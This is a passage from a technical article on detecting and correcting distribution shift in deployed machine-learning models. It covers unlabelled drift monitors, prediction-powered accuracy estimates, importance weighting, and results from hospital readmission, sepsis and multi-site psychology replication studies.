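The drop in confidence did better than CALD on both measures, but it would miss failures in which the model's confidence stays high. This comparison tested alarms, so it does not show how accurately confidence predicts the size of the error.

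### Concept shifts that leave no trace

Nguyen and colleagues also permuted the class labels in the deployment batches while leaving the inputs as they were. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift, although accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On the exception, a dataset of forest types, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs as well. When the researchers changed the class frequencies instead, accuracy barely moved, but the AUC was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets. CALD therefore missed changes that greatly reduced accuracy and detected others that barely affected it, as we should expect of any monitor that uses only inputs.

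The term "concept drift" can obscure this limit. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for what it calls concept drift, but states that the test can detect only changes that affect the inputs. The test splits the training data, a reference sample and the new data into batches, then checks whether the training batches are, on average, further from the new batches than from the reference batches. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) reports good detection of concept drift in wireless networks. The drift in its data comes mainly from new classes, such as locations absent from the training data, and these change the inputs too.

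### What an unlabelled check can support

Unlabelled checks are most useful for ranking models and for deciding when to investigate. A ranking can stay correct under a concept shift that makes the error estimates wrong. If deployment staff mislabel a random 10% of patients, the measured errors of the two diagnostic models rise from 14% and 13% to 21.2% and 20.4%, but the second model is still better. However, a change that affects only old patients could reverse the order, because the second model's advantage is on those patients.

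An alarm is a reason to inspect the inputs and collect some labels. But neither an alarm nor its absence settles how accurate the model is, so no unlabelled check should certify that a model meets an accuracy requirement. Anyone who publishes an accuracy estimate made without deployment labels should state:

- which relation they assume is unchanged, p(y|x) or p(x|y), and why;
- how well the source covers the deployment cases, with the effective sample size of the validation data;
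- how they estimated the weights, and whether training used the same ones;
- for weights based on features, what evidence there is that the features retain the relevant information;
- for confidence-based estimates, why they expect confidence to relate to accuracy as it did in the source;
- how many models they compared, and whether the final estimate comes from separate cases;
- for a monitor, the batch size, the false alarm rate per batch and whether they fixed the settings in advance;
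- how much the estimate could change if the relation between inputs and labels has shifted by a plausible amount.

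## Using a small labelled deployment sample

If staff label a random sample of deployment cases, the model's accuracy on them is an unbiased estimate of its deployment accuracy under any kind of shift. The estimate doesn't require p(y|x) or p(x|y) to have stayed the same, and its only uncertainty comes from the size of the sample.

### How many labels a measurement takes

If a model has accuracy a on n randomly sampled and labelled deployment examples, the 95% confidence interval for its deployment accuracy is roughly a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n). If a is 80%, 100 labels give an interval of about ±8 percentage points, 400 give ±4 and 1,600 give ±2.

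Showing that a model meets a requirement takes more labels than these widths suggest. Suppose a hospital requires at least 75% accuracy and the model's true accuracy is 80%. About 250 labels give an interval of ±5 points, but sampling error puts its lower end below 75% about half the time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) starts from the standard planning formula. For an 80% chance that the lower end is above the requirement, the number of labels needed is a(1 − a) × (1.96 + 0.84)² divided by the squared gap between the true accuracy a and the requirement. Here that is 0.16 × 7.84/0.05², or about 500 labels.

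### Narrowing the interval with predictions

Unlabelled deployment inputs can narrow the interval without any assumption about the shift. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, and trace its simplest form to survey sampling. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to a classifier's accuracy, using its highest class probability (its confidence) to predict whether it is right:

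```
estimate = λ × average confidence on the N unlabelled inputs
         + average of (c_i − λ × confidence_i) over the n labelled cases
```

Here c_i is 1 if the model is right about case i and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model is right on 78 of 100 labelled cases, with an average confidence of 86% on them and 88% on 10,000 unlabelled inputs. With λ = 1, the estimate is 88% + 78% − 86% = 80%. The labelled cases happened to be slightly harder than usual, and the method corrects for this. Average confidence alone would have given 88%.

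The two confidence terms cancel on average because the labelled cases are a random sample. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the confidence scores are meaningless. How much they help depends on their correlation ρ with correctness. With the best λ, the variance is

```
[a(1 − a)/n] × [1 − ρ² N/(n + N)]
```

When N is much larger than n, the method reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², a rule of thumb that Chen and colleagues recommend. On ImageNet, Boyeau and colleagues found that the method increased the effective number of labels by about 50%. That corresponds to a ρ² of about 1/3, which would narrow the 100-label interval from ±7.8 to ±6.4 points.

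The gain can be much smaller. In the clinic with the rapid test, the model's confidence is always either 82% or 89%, and it predicts the model's errors so poorly that ρ² is only about 1%. A developer can replace confidence with any other prediction of the model's loss, including one learned from the source data. The result then resembles the doubly robust estimator, but uses deployment labels in place of weighted source labels. If p(y|x) has changed, using the source data makes the interval wider than it could have been but does not bias the estimate.

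With very few labels, choosing λ from the data can give a worse estimate than using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the method beats the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), a threshold of 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the accuracy also introduces bias and tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and swapping the roles of the halves avoids this, but raises the required correlation for 20 labels to 0.35.

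### Finding the cause of a drop

Deployment labels can also show why a model has become worse. In the earlier example where the disease has changed among old patients, the source error is 8%, the weighted source error is 14% and the deployment error is 23%. The 6-point gap between the source and weighted source errors comes from the changed mix of ages. The 9-point gap between the weighted source and deployment errors comes from the changed relation between inputs and labels. With 1,000 source patients and 100 deployment labels, the 95% interval for the 9-point gap is about ±9 points, so the gap is barely distinguishable from zero. With 400 deployment labels, the interval is ±5.4 points.

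The split depends on which change we make first. If we first change the relation and keep the source's mix of ages, the error rises from 8% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%. The changed relation then accounts for only 3 points of the increase, and the changed inputs for 12.

Comparing the weighted source error with the deployment error also requires good overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle poor overlap by comparing the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations. They define a shared input distribution

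```
s(x) proportional to p_s(x) p_t(x) / [p_s(x) + p_t(x)]
```

and split the change in error into three parts:

```
(source relation on shared inputs)     − (source error)                        more hard but familiar cases
(deployment relation on shared inputs) − (source relation on shared inputs)    changed p(y|x)
(deployment error)                     − (deployment relation on shared inputs)  cases rare or absent in the source
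```

To estimate the middle quantities, the developer trains a classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs, as for ordinary importance weights. With samples of equal size, the developer weights each source loss by P(deployment|x) and each deployment loss by P(source|x), then divides each set of weights by its sum. Because these weights start as probabilities, no case can get an enormous weight just because it is rare in the source.

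In the two-group example, the shared distribution is 64% young and 36% old. The source relation gives an error of 0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 20% = 10.4% on it, and the deployment relation gives 0.64 × 5% + 0.36 × 35% = 15.8%. The table also shows the result if only one source patient in a thousand is old:

| Old patients in the source | Hard but familiar cases | Changed p(y\|x) | Cases rare in the source | Total rise in error |
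|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 points | 5.4 points | 7.2 points | 15.0 points |
| 0.1% | 0.0 points | 0.1 points | 17.9 points | 18.0 points |

Because the source has so few old patients, nearly all of the rise is attributed to rare cases, even though the disease has changed just as much as before. This is reasonable, since the source contains almost no evidence of the original relation for these patients. But it means that a small middle term does not rule out concept shift.

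Each part suggests a different remedy. Weighting suits hard but familiar cases, rare cases call for new data about them, and a changed p(y|x) calls for new labels or a missing input. Cai and colleagues tried one remedy of each kind on models that predict employment from US census data:

| Training data | Main cause identified | Remedy | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; deployed in Maryland | Changed p(y\|x) | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
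| Only people aged 25 or under | Cases rare or absent in the source | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | Changed inputs, with more hard but familiar cases | Weight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

The researchers created these shifts, so they knew the right answers in advance. The Maryland case still shows that an apparent concept shift can come from an unrecorded input. Education levels differ between the two states, and the old data become useful again once the model includes education.

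They also used the method to explain why DANN, which forces the source and deployment features to match, did no better on satellite images than ordinary training. DANN reduced the loss from changed features, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew.

### Generalised importance weighting

When the source lacks some deployment cases altogether, labels from deployment can fill the gap. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four relations between the supports of the two distributions, meaning the sets of cases that have positive probability:

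| Relation | Example | Ordinary weighting |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are the same | Both hospitals treat young and old patients | Valid |
| The source support is wider | Only the source hospital also treats children | Valid |
| The deployment support is wider | Only the deployment hospital also treats children | Omits the children |
| The supports partly overlap | One hospital treats children and adults, the other adults and pregnant women | Omits the cases found only in deployment |

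Their method, generalised importance weighting, adds the missing part of the deployment risk:

```
deployment risk = α × (weighted source risk, for deployment cases the source covers)
                + (1 − α) × (average loss on deployment cases the source does not cover)
```

Here α is the share of deployment cases that the source covers, and the weights make the source resemble only those cases. In the two-group example, α = 0.4 if the source contains only young patients. With the original error rates, the formula gives 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, the correct deployment error. The 20% comes from labelled old patients in deployment.

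The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly on the source data and use it to turn inputs into features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the source features. This method learns a boundary around a single set of points and scores how far inside it a new point lies.
3. Divide the labelled deployment cases into those inside and outside the boundary, and estimate α as the share inside.
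4. Train the network on both terms at once, using dynamic importance weighting with the inside cases for the first term and the outside cases directly for the second.

Fang and colleagues tested this on images, using two labelled deployment images per digit or ten per object class. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. "Fine-tuning" means training on the source data and then on the labelled deployment images.

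| Source and deployment | Labels alone | Fine-tuning | Dynamic weighting | Generalised weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even: digits 0–3, then 0–9 | 78.9% | 88.3% | 80.5% | 95.2% |
| Odd or even: digits 0–3, then 2–9 | 79.9% | 86.3% | 75.1% | 90.9% |
| Ten digits: red, then three colours | 31.2% | 80.4% | 39.5% | 93.9% |
| 20 object groups: two of five classes in each, then all five | 28.6% | 42.8% | 55.8% | 59.7% |
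| Same, with 40% of source labels wrong | 29.2% | 39.5% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| Same, with 100 times fewer source images in half of the groups | 28.5% | 36.6% | 26.4% | 40.3% |

Generalised weighting was the best of these four methods in every row. Its lead was largest on the coloured digits, where ordinary weighting can use only the red digits. On the object groups without further changes, a method outside these four, which draws images of the same class together across the two populations, did slightly better, at 60.9%.

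The support vector machine separated covered from uncovered images cleanly in these tests, but this may be harder with real patients. Treating uncovered images as covered matters more than the opposite mistake. On odd and even digits with 20% wrong labels, treating half of the uncovered images as covered reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 89.0%, while the opposite mistake reduced it only to 94.0%.

A more basic limitation is that the boundary depends only on the inputs. If only the deployment hospital counts a condition as a complication, as in the earlier example, the method would place the affected patients inside the boundary, where weighting cannot correct their labels. Fang and colleagues consider such changes very rare, but a revised labelling rule can easily produce one.

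### What labels add under covariate shift

Deployment labels can be valuable even if p(y|x) has not changed and the source covers every deployment case. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this value with a transfer exponent γ. For every ball B(x, r) of radius r around a typical deployment input x, it satisfies

```
source probability of B(x, r) ≥ C × (r/Δ)^γ × deployment probability of B(x, r)
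```

where C is a positive constant and Δ is the diameter of the input space. The exponent describes how quickly source data can thin out as we look more closely around a deployment case.

If the density ratio is bounded, γ is 0. Source labels are then about as useful as deployment labels, and deployment labels make the error fall at a faster rate only if they far outnumber source labels. If γ = 1, a deployment label can be worth about ten source labels within a radius of Δ/10, ignoring the constant. If γ = 2, it can be worth about a hundred. If the source misses part of the deployment population, γ is infinite and source labels have little effect on the rate at which the error falls.

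Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bounds hold even when both input distributions are known exactly, so more unlabelled inputs cannot replace the missing labels, however accurate the importance weights become. Kpotufe and Martinet also give a procedure that requests deployment labels only when they help and does not need the value of γ. The theory covers classifiers built on few assumptions about the true relation between inputs and labels, so a simple model that happens to be correct may need fewer deployment labels.

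### Testing a proposed correction as outcomes arrive

Labels often arrive one at a time, and a developer may already have a correction in mind. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) presents a way to test that correction as the labels arrive. The developer fixes the label shift weights w(y) in advance and uses them to correct the source model's probabilities by Bayes' rule. The test starts with a score of 1 and, for each new label, multiplies the score by the label's corrected probability divided by its probability under the source model.

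In the clinic, label shift implies weights of 1.6 for ill patients and 0.4 for healthy ones:

| Test and outcome | Source probability | Corrected probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, ill | 81.8% | 94.7% | 1.16 |
| Positive, healthy | 18.2% | 5.3% | 0.29 |
| Negative, ill | 11.1% | 33.3% | 3.00 |
| Negative, healthy | 88.9% | 66.7% | 0.75 |

If the source probabilities are still correct, each factor averages 1, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The clinic can therefore check after every patient and accept the correction as soon as the score passes 20. If label shift is the true explanation, this takes about 31 patients on average. The clinic could not have distinguished label shift from covariate shift here using unlabelled inputs alone.

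In Choi's test, a low score does not refute the correction. But the same argument works with the roles reversed, so the clinic can reject the correction if the score falls below 1/20. Under covariate shift, reaching that threshold takes about 27 patients.

In Choi's simulations of a regression model, the test's false alarm rate over 200 outcomes was 3.25%. When the outcomes had shifted by one standard deviation, the test detected the shift within 50 outcomes in 96% of runs, compared with 99% for a test whose sample size had to be fixed beforehand. The test's main weakness is that it depends on the source model's calibration. When the source model underestimated the variance of the outcomes by a factor of two, the false alarm rate rose to 36%. Passing the threshold also does not show that the weights are the right size, since a correction that is too large or too small can still predict better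 than none.

### Weighting, fine-tuning or starting again

Source data are less useful when p(y|x) has changed. If it has not changed, the 1,000 weighted source patients give as accurate an estimate of the diagnostic model's error as about 390 deployment labels. If the disease has changed among old patients, the weighted estimate is 9 points too low, and about 21 random deployment labels would give an equally accurate one.

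The image experiments above suggest that a few labels are rarely enough to train a model on their own. Training on the labels alone gave the lowest accuracy in four of the six rows of the table. Fine-tuning beat dynamic weighting on the digits, where most deployment cases were of unfamiliar kinds. Dynamic weighting did better on the object groups, unless the source classes were very unbalanced.

These are rough working rules, and a large network needs more labels than a regression with five inputs:

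| Kind of shift | Tens of labels | Hundreds of labels | Thousands of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with good overlap | Weight the source and keep the labels for measurement | Weight the source and add some labels to the training data | Compare weighting with labels alone |
| Label shift | Correct the model's probabilities and test the correction | Count the class frequencies and correct the probabilities | Compare correction with labels alone |
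| Widespread change in p(y\|x) | Measure the error, and stop using the model if it is too high | Fine-tune | Train on the labels alone |
| Deployment cases missing from the source | Use the model only on covered cases | Fine-tune or use generalised weighting | Compare generalised weighting with labels alone |

The cases used for the final measurement should not also be used for training. With a few hundred labels, cross-validation wastes less data than a single split. Reusing cases is a particular risk with generalised weighting, because Fang and colleagues train and validate on the same uncovered cases, which they warn may cause overfitting.

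### Random and targeted labelling

Labelling cases at random is simplest, but selecting them deliberately can give a more precise estimate. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) prioritise cases where the model is uncertain and rely more on its predictions elsewhere. The developer must then weight each label by the inverse of its probability of selection.

Suppose the deployment hospital has 400 young and 600 old patients and labels 20 of the young and 180 of the old. If the model's error rate is 5% on young patients and 35% on old ones, the labelled sample contains 1 error among the young and 63 among the old. The unweighted error rate is 64/200 = 32%. Each labelled young patient represents 400/20 = 20 patients and each labelled old patient represents 600/180 = 3.33, so the weighted error rate is (1 × 20 + 63 × 3.33)/1,000 = 23%, which matches the error rate across all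 1,000 patients.

Every case must have some chance of selection, and very small chances create very large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that targeted labelling can give noisy estimates and wide intervals when the uncertainty scores are poor. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian et al., 2026) reduces this risk by mixing the targeted probabilities with a small share of random selection. Its method also subtracts a predicted loss from each true loss, as in prediction-powered inference, and is more likely to select cases where this difference is likely to be large. It gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods on tabular and image data.

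Targeted labelling works best when the developer has one clear question. Labels chosen to estimate overall accuracy, for example, may cover too few young patients to estimate the model's error on them. If the developer doesn't yet know what has gone wrong, a random sample is safer.

### Late and missing outcomes

Hospitals and banks often get labels as a by-product of their work, but these are rarely a random sample. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients will develop a complication within 90 days, 120 of them in the first 30. After 30 days, the only patients with known outcomes are the 120 who have had a complication, because the others can't be counted as complication-free until day 90. Treating these pending patients as healthy gives a complication rate of 12% instead of 20%. The simplest remedy is to include only patients who entered at least 90 days ago, although this delays the detection of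 any new shift.

Some deployment cases never get labels. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, and a doctor may order a definitive test only for patients who seem ill. Inverse-probability weighting can correct for this selective labelling if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label, and if that chance does not depend on the outcome once we know x. The second condition is the covariate shift assumption applied to labelled and unlabelled deployment cases. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) relies on it to prove that its estimator is unbiased.

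Doctors can easily violate this condition because they notice things that the records leave out. Suppose the model is wrong for 35% of old patients. Many of the patients it gets wrong look unwell, so doctors follow up 80% of them and 40% of the others. The error rate among the labelled old patients is then 0.28/(0.28 + 0.26) = 52%. Weighting by age cannot correct this, since all old patients get the same weight. The hospital needs to follow up a small random sample of patients regardless of what their doctors decide, which would also show how biased the routine labels are.

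## How weighting has performed between real sites and populations

To test a correction on real data, researchers need outcomes from both populations. They can then hide the deployment outcomes, apply the correction, and compare the result with what happened. Those outcomes are often missing. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, reviewed 64 studies that applied an estimated effect, usually from a clinical trial, to another population. Twenty of the studies addressed a practical question, and the other 44 mainly introduced new methods. Of those 20, nine had complete treatment and outcome data for the new population, two had some, and nine had none, so the results of those last nine could not be checked this way.

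### Psychiatric readmissions at four hospitals

*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is one of the clearest tests for prediction models. It covers four Boston hospitals in the same health system. The models predicted whether a patient with a mood or psychotic disorder would be readmitted for any reason within 30 days of discharge. The inputs were age, sex, race, length of stay and four types of diagnosis: psychosis, mood disorder, anxiety and substance use disorder.

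| | McLean | Massachusetts General | Brigham and Women's | Faulkner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 29,845 | 18,772 | 1,406 | 1,053 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 28.3% | 43.3% | 32.9% | 21.1% |
| Mean age | 34.9 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Black patients | 5.1% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| Anxiety diagnosis | 36.7% | 29.8% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Odds ratio of readmission per extra day of stay | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.013 | 1.010 |

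(The four counts add up to 51,076, although the article gives a total of 52,237.)

Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest at each hospital and tested them at all four. To keep the comparison fair, they trained every model on random subsamples the size of the smallest hospital's training set, and repeated this 100 times. They computed inverse-odds weights with a logistic regression and used the new hospital's outcomes only to score the models.

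Without weights, models predicting readmission had an average F1 score of 0.661 at the hospital where they were trained and 0.616 at other hospitals. (F1 combines the share of readmissions that a model identifies with the share of its readmission predictions that are correct.) With weights, almost none of the scores at other hospitals improved substantially, and Ren and colleagues describe the effect as negligible or even negative. Adding four socioeconomic variables, such as insurance type and the median income of the patient's area, made no noticeable difference.

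The results suggest that the sites differed by more than covariate shift. In the last row of the table, ten extra days in hospital were associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General but 14% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. An anxiety diagnosis was associated with lower odds at Massachusetts General (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly higher odds at McLean (1.10).

A difference in p(y|x) is the more likely explanation for the different coefficients, though the coefficients alone do not prove it. A straight line fitted to a curve also changes its slope when the distribution of inputs shifts, and Ren and colleagues suggest that the relation between length of stay and readmission may be U-shaped at Massachusetts General. But weighting should help in that case, and it did not. The two hospitals with opposite slopes also have similar lengths of stay, with medians of six and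 five days. The difference in p(y|x) could come from illnesses that the inputs leave out or from case severity, since McLean is a specialist psychiatric hospital.

Coding habits may also differ between hospitals, which can distort both the weights and the model. If doctors at McLean record anxiety more readily than doctors at Faulkner, part of the gap between 36.7% and 20.2% comes from recording practices rather than differences between patients. Weighting would still adjust for that part of the gap by giving McLean's patients with recorded anxiety less influence.

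The study does not show how much of the loss each cause explains. It reports no balance checks or effective sample sizes for the weighted data, so poor weights could be partly responsible. Weighting on race alone to match Brigham and Women's would reduce McLean's 1,053 stays to an effective sample size of about 570. There was also little predictive power to preserve, since even the hospitals' own models had an AUC of no more than 0.6 at three of the four hospitals.

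### Sepsis and other clinical predictions

Weighting has done better elsewhere in medicine, though there is very little evidence. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) screened 1,761 articles for methods of developing clinical prediction models that will work in new populations. They included 18, of which four used density-ratio weighting.

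In one of the four, Gao and colleagues predicted sepsis in hospital patients, using inverse-odds weights from a penalised logistic regression or a random forest. The weighted models consistently ranked patients by risk better, but their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of the predicted probabilities, did not improve uniformly, particularly for complex models. This matters if doctors act on the probability itself and not just on the ranking.

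Steingrimsson and colleagues tested inverse-odds weighting in a simulation. Weighting made little difference when the model had the right form but significantly reduced the squared error when it did not, as Shimodaira's theory predicts. A related method, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to recognise target cases and uses its probabilities to weight the training data or to choose source cases for comparing models. Its developers tested it on credit scoring, and Ploddi and colleagues report that it has been little used in clinical prediction.

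Ploddi and colleagues' top recommendation is to compare all these methods on simulated and real data with different kinds of shift. Their search ended in August 2023, so it could not include the negative result on readmissions. They also left out methods that update an existing model, which many hospitals would try first.

They are too pessimistic in suggesting that these weights probably bring no benefit when the two populations are entirely separate, because overlap then fails. Two hospitals with no patients in common can still treat people with the same ages, diagnoses and test results, which is all that overlap requires.

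Jeanselme and colleagues cite two more disappointing results from intensive care, which concern adaptation methods more generally. Spathis and Hyland found that several state-of-the-art methods did not improve predictions of death at new hospitals. Guo and colleagues found the same for predictions in later years.

### How often the relation itself changes

Ren and colleagues studied only four hospitals, but their result does not seem unusual in light of larger collections of tabular data. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled the WhyShift benchmark from natural shifts, such as the move from California to Puerto Rico. They used the method of Cai and colleagues to split the fall in accuracy into its causes for 169 pairs of source and deployment populations, in each of which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points.

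A change in p(y|x) was the main cause of the fall in performance in most pairs. The first version of the paper gives the share of such pairs as 80% in one place and 87% in another. In 70% of the pairs, the change in p(y|x) explained more than 60% of the fall.

These percentages describe only large failures. A mild covariate shift that lowers a model's accuracy by two points would not be among the 169 pairs. The split can also understate concept shift by missing a change in the relation between inputs and labels among cases that are rare in the source.

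The later version covers five datasets and 60,000 combinations of methods and settings. It tests distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the source, and methods for imbalanced data. None of these methods did better overall than ordinary training, and the choice of model class and settings mattered more than the details of the robust method. The results show that emphasising different source cases does not reliably improve performance, but they do not directly test importance weighting, because robust optimisation does not use the actual deployment inputs.

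A follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), extends the benchmark to 7,650 natural shifts between places, in data on income, mobility and public health insurance. It suggests why p(y|x) is fairly stable for images but less so for tables. People label a photograph of a cat in much the same way everywhere, but a table usually leaves out variables that affect the outcome, and when those variables change, so does the relation between the recorded inputs and the label. The employment model for Maryland had this problem until Cai and colleagues added education as an input.

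### The same experiment at 65 sites

Hospitals and states differ in so many ways that it is perhaps unsurprising when weighting fails. Psychologists have produced an easier test by repeating the same experiments at many sites, with every team trying to follow the same instructions. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) analysed two such projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, which together include 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. One experiment tests whether people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses.

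For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites and pretended that the second had reported only its participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They adjusted the first site's result to these characteristics with entropy balancing or a doubly robust estimator. They calculated a 95% prediction interval for the second site's result and checked whether it contained the actual result.

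If covariate shift were the only difference between the sites, about 95% of the adjusted intervals should have contained the second site's result. Coverage was lower than that in both projects. For some hypotheses, it was even lower than for intervals that ignored the shift, because the adjusted intervals underestimated the remaining uncertainty. The adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimate closer to the second site's result.

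Other evidence on treatment effects is mixed. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes by Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. They also cite Kern and colleagues, who found that adjustment was unbiased on average across the sites of another project. These findings can both be true, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average even when the estimates for individual sites are far off.

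### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

Jin and colleagues propose using the size of the covariate shift to estimate how large the remaining shift might be. To compare the two, they measure both in standard deviations:

```
covariate shift:  t_X = √[ (1/L) Σ_l (E_t[X_l] − E_s[X_l])² / Var_s(X_l) ]
remaining shift:  t_r = E_t[φ − φ_s(X)] / sd_s(φ − φ_s(X))
```

Here X_1, ..., X_L are the covariates, which the formula assumes are uncorrelated. φ is the quantity whose average matters, and φ_s(X) is its expected value in the source given the covariates. Calculating t_r requires deployment outcomes, but calculating t_X does not.

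For most pairs of sites, the remaining shift was no larger than the covariate shift, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger. This suggests the interval

```
adjusted estimate ± t_X × sd_s(φ − φ_s(X))
```

For the diagnostic model, φ is the loss, and the standard deviation in the formula is 0.26. If the share of old patients rises from 20% to 24%, t_X is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1, the weighted error is 8.6%, and the interval runs from 6.0% to 11.2%. In the original example the share rises to 60%, so t_X is 1 and the interval runs from 0% to about 40%. This second interval contains 23%, the true error in the version where the disease has changed, but it is too wide to be much use.

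In the replication projects, these intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than intervals based on the worst case. When Jin and colleagues had results for other hypotheses at the same sites, they could set the limits from the observed ratios of t_r to t_X. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were almost as narrow as those based on the true ratios.

They explain the pattern with a model of random shifts, which divides a population into many small, equally probable pieces and multiplies the probability of each by an independent random factor. No characteristic has a special role, so recorded and unrecorded characteristics tend to shift by similar amounts. The model is plausible for teams that try to copy each other and deviate by accident.

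Even so, the proposal rests on an empirical regularity and does not identify the result at the new site, because the source data and the deployment covariates are compatible with any value of t_r. If a hospital redefines a complication while its patients stay the same, t_X is close to 0 in a large sample, and the interval narrows around the old error rate, however wrong the model has become. Jin and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which researchers recruit participants so that the recorded characteristics match exactly across sites. Unrecorded characteristics may still differ, and that difference cannot be detected from the covariates.

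The random-shift model doesn't guarantee 95% coverage either. With many covariates, it implies only that the ratio t_r/t_X is no more spread out than a standard normal variable, which lies between −1 and 1 just 68% of the time. Coverage was higher in these experiments, but the model doesn't imply that it will be higher elsewhere.

A third dataset shows that the pattern depends on how a study's sites are chosen. It covers four hypotheses and 13 groups of participants whom the researchers deliberately chose to differ. The intervals still had valid coverage but were wider than necessary, probably because the researchers had varied the recorded characteristics more than the unrecorded ones. A change in a hospital's labelling rule would instead shift unrecorded factors more than recorded ones. A developer should therefore calculate the ratios at several labelled sites of the same kind before relying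 on such intervals for a prediction model.

### Modelling how doctors order tests

Every correction so far uses some information about the deployment inputs, but other methods train without any. Ploddi and colleagues describe one by Reps and colleagues, who combined models from several healthcare databases and tested the result on a database they had left out. The combined model ranked new patients better, but its probabilities were still poorly calibrated.

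Jeanselme and colleagues address shift that arises because staff decide when to test a patient and for what. Suppose 10% of intensive-care patients will die, on weekdays and weekends alike. On weekdays, staff order a blood test for 80% of those who will die and 40% of the others. On weekends, when fewer staff are on duty, they order it for 80% and 20%. The risk of death among tested patients is then 18% on weekdays and 31% on weekends. Weighting weekday patients by whether they had the test would lower the share tested from 44% to the weekend share of 26%, but leave the risk among tested patients at 18%.

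The proposed model, DeepJoint, is a recurrent neural network that processes a patient's test results in sequence and builds an internal summary. It uses this summary to predict survival, the time until the next test, and which tests staff will order. The last two tasks force the summary to represent how staff order tests, which should make it less dependent on habits specific to weekdays.

The data came from 31,692 intensive-care patients at a single hospital between 2001 and 2012, of whom 6,827 arrived at a weekend. The inputs were 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours. Jeanselme and colleagues trained one version of each model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, with training sets of equal size, and tested both on other weekend patients. The measure was the C-index, which is roughly the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by how soon they die. The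 "transfer loss" is the absolute difference between the two versions. These are the results for deaths within seven days, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | Trained on weekdays, tested on weekends | Trained and tested on weekends | Transfer loss | Transfer loss from weekends to weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.014 (0.012) | 0.005 (0.003) |
| Same inputs, predicts only survival | 0.707 | 0.697 | 0.015 (0.011) | 0.014 (0.005) |
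| Ignores the ordering process | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.032 (0.017) | 0.019 (0.005) |

DeepJoint's transfer loss of 0.014 is less than half the 0.032 of the model that ignores the ordering process, but the uncertainty is large. If the errors were independent, the gap of 0.018 would have a standard deviation of 0.021. Both models were tested on the same patients, so a direct comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't give one. Noise also adds to each loss, because the loss is an absolute difference and can't be negative. The second model had a transfer loss of 0.015 even though its average score was higher when it trained on weekdays.

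The reverse direction gives stronger evidence against ignoring the ordering process, since the losses of 0.005 and 0.019 differ by much more than their standard deviations. The evidence for predicting the ordering process, instead of only including it among the inputs, is weaker. On weekend patients, the first two models had nearly the same loss. On weekday patients, DeepJoint did better at seven days, but at 30 days its loss was 0.011, compared with 0.004 for the model with the same inputs.

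The experiment did not include a weighted model, so it does not show that DeepJoint is better than weighting. The standard deviations come from resampling the test predictions and leave out the variation between training runs. Test ordering was also not the only difference between weekend and weekday patients. About 8.5% of weekend patients died within seven days, compared with 6.5% of weekday patients, and many of their test results differed. The supporting theory covers only very small shifts, so performance after a move to another hospital would need to be tested separately.

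### The studies compared

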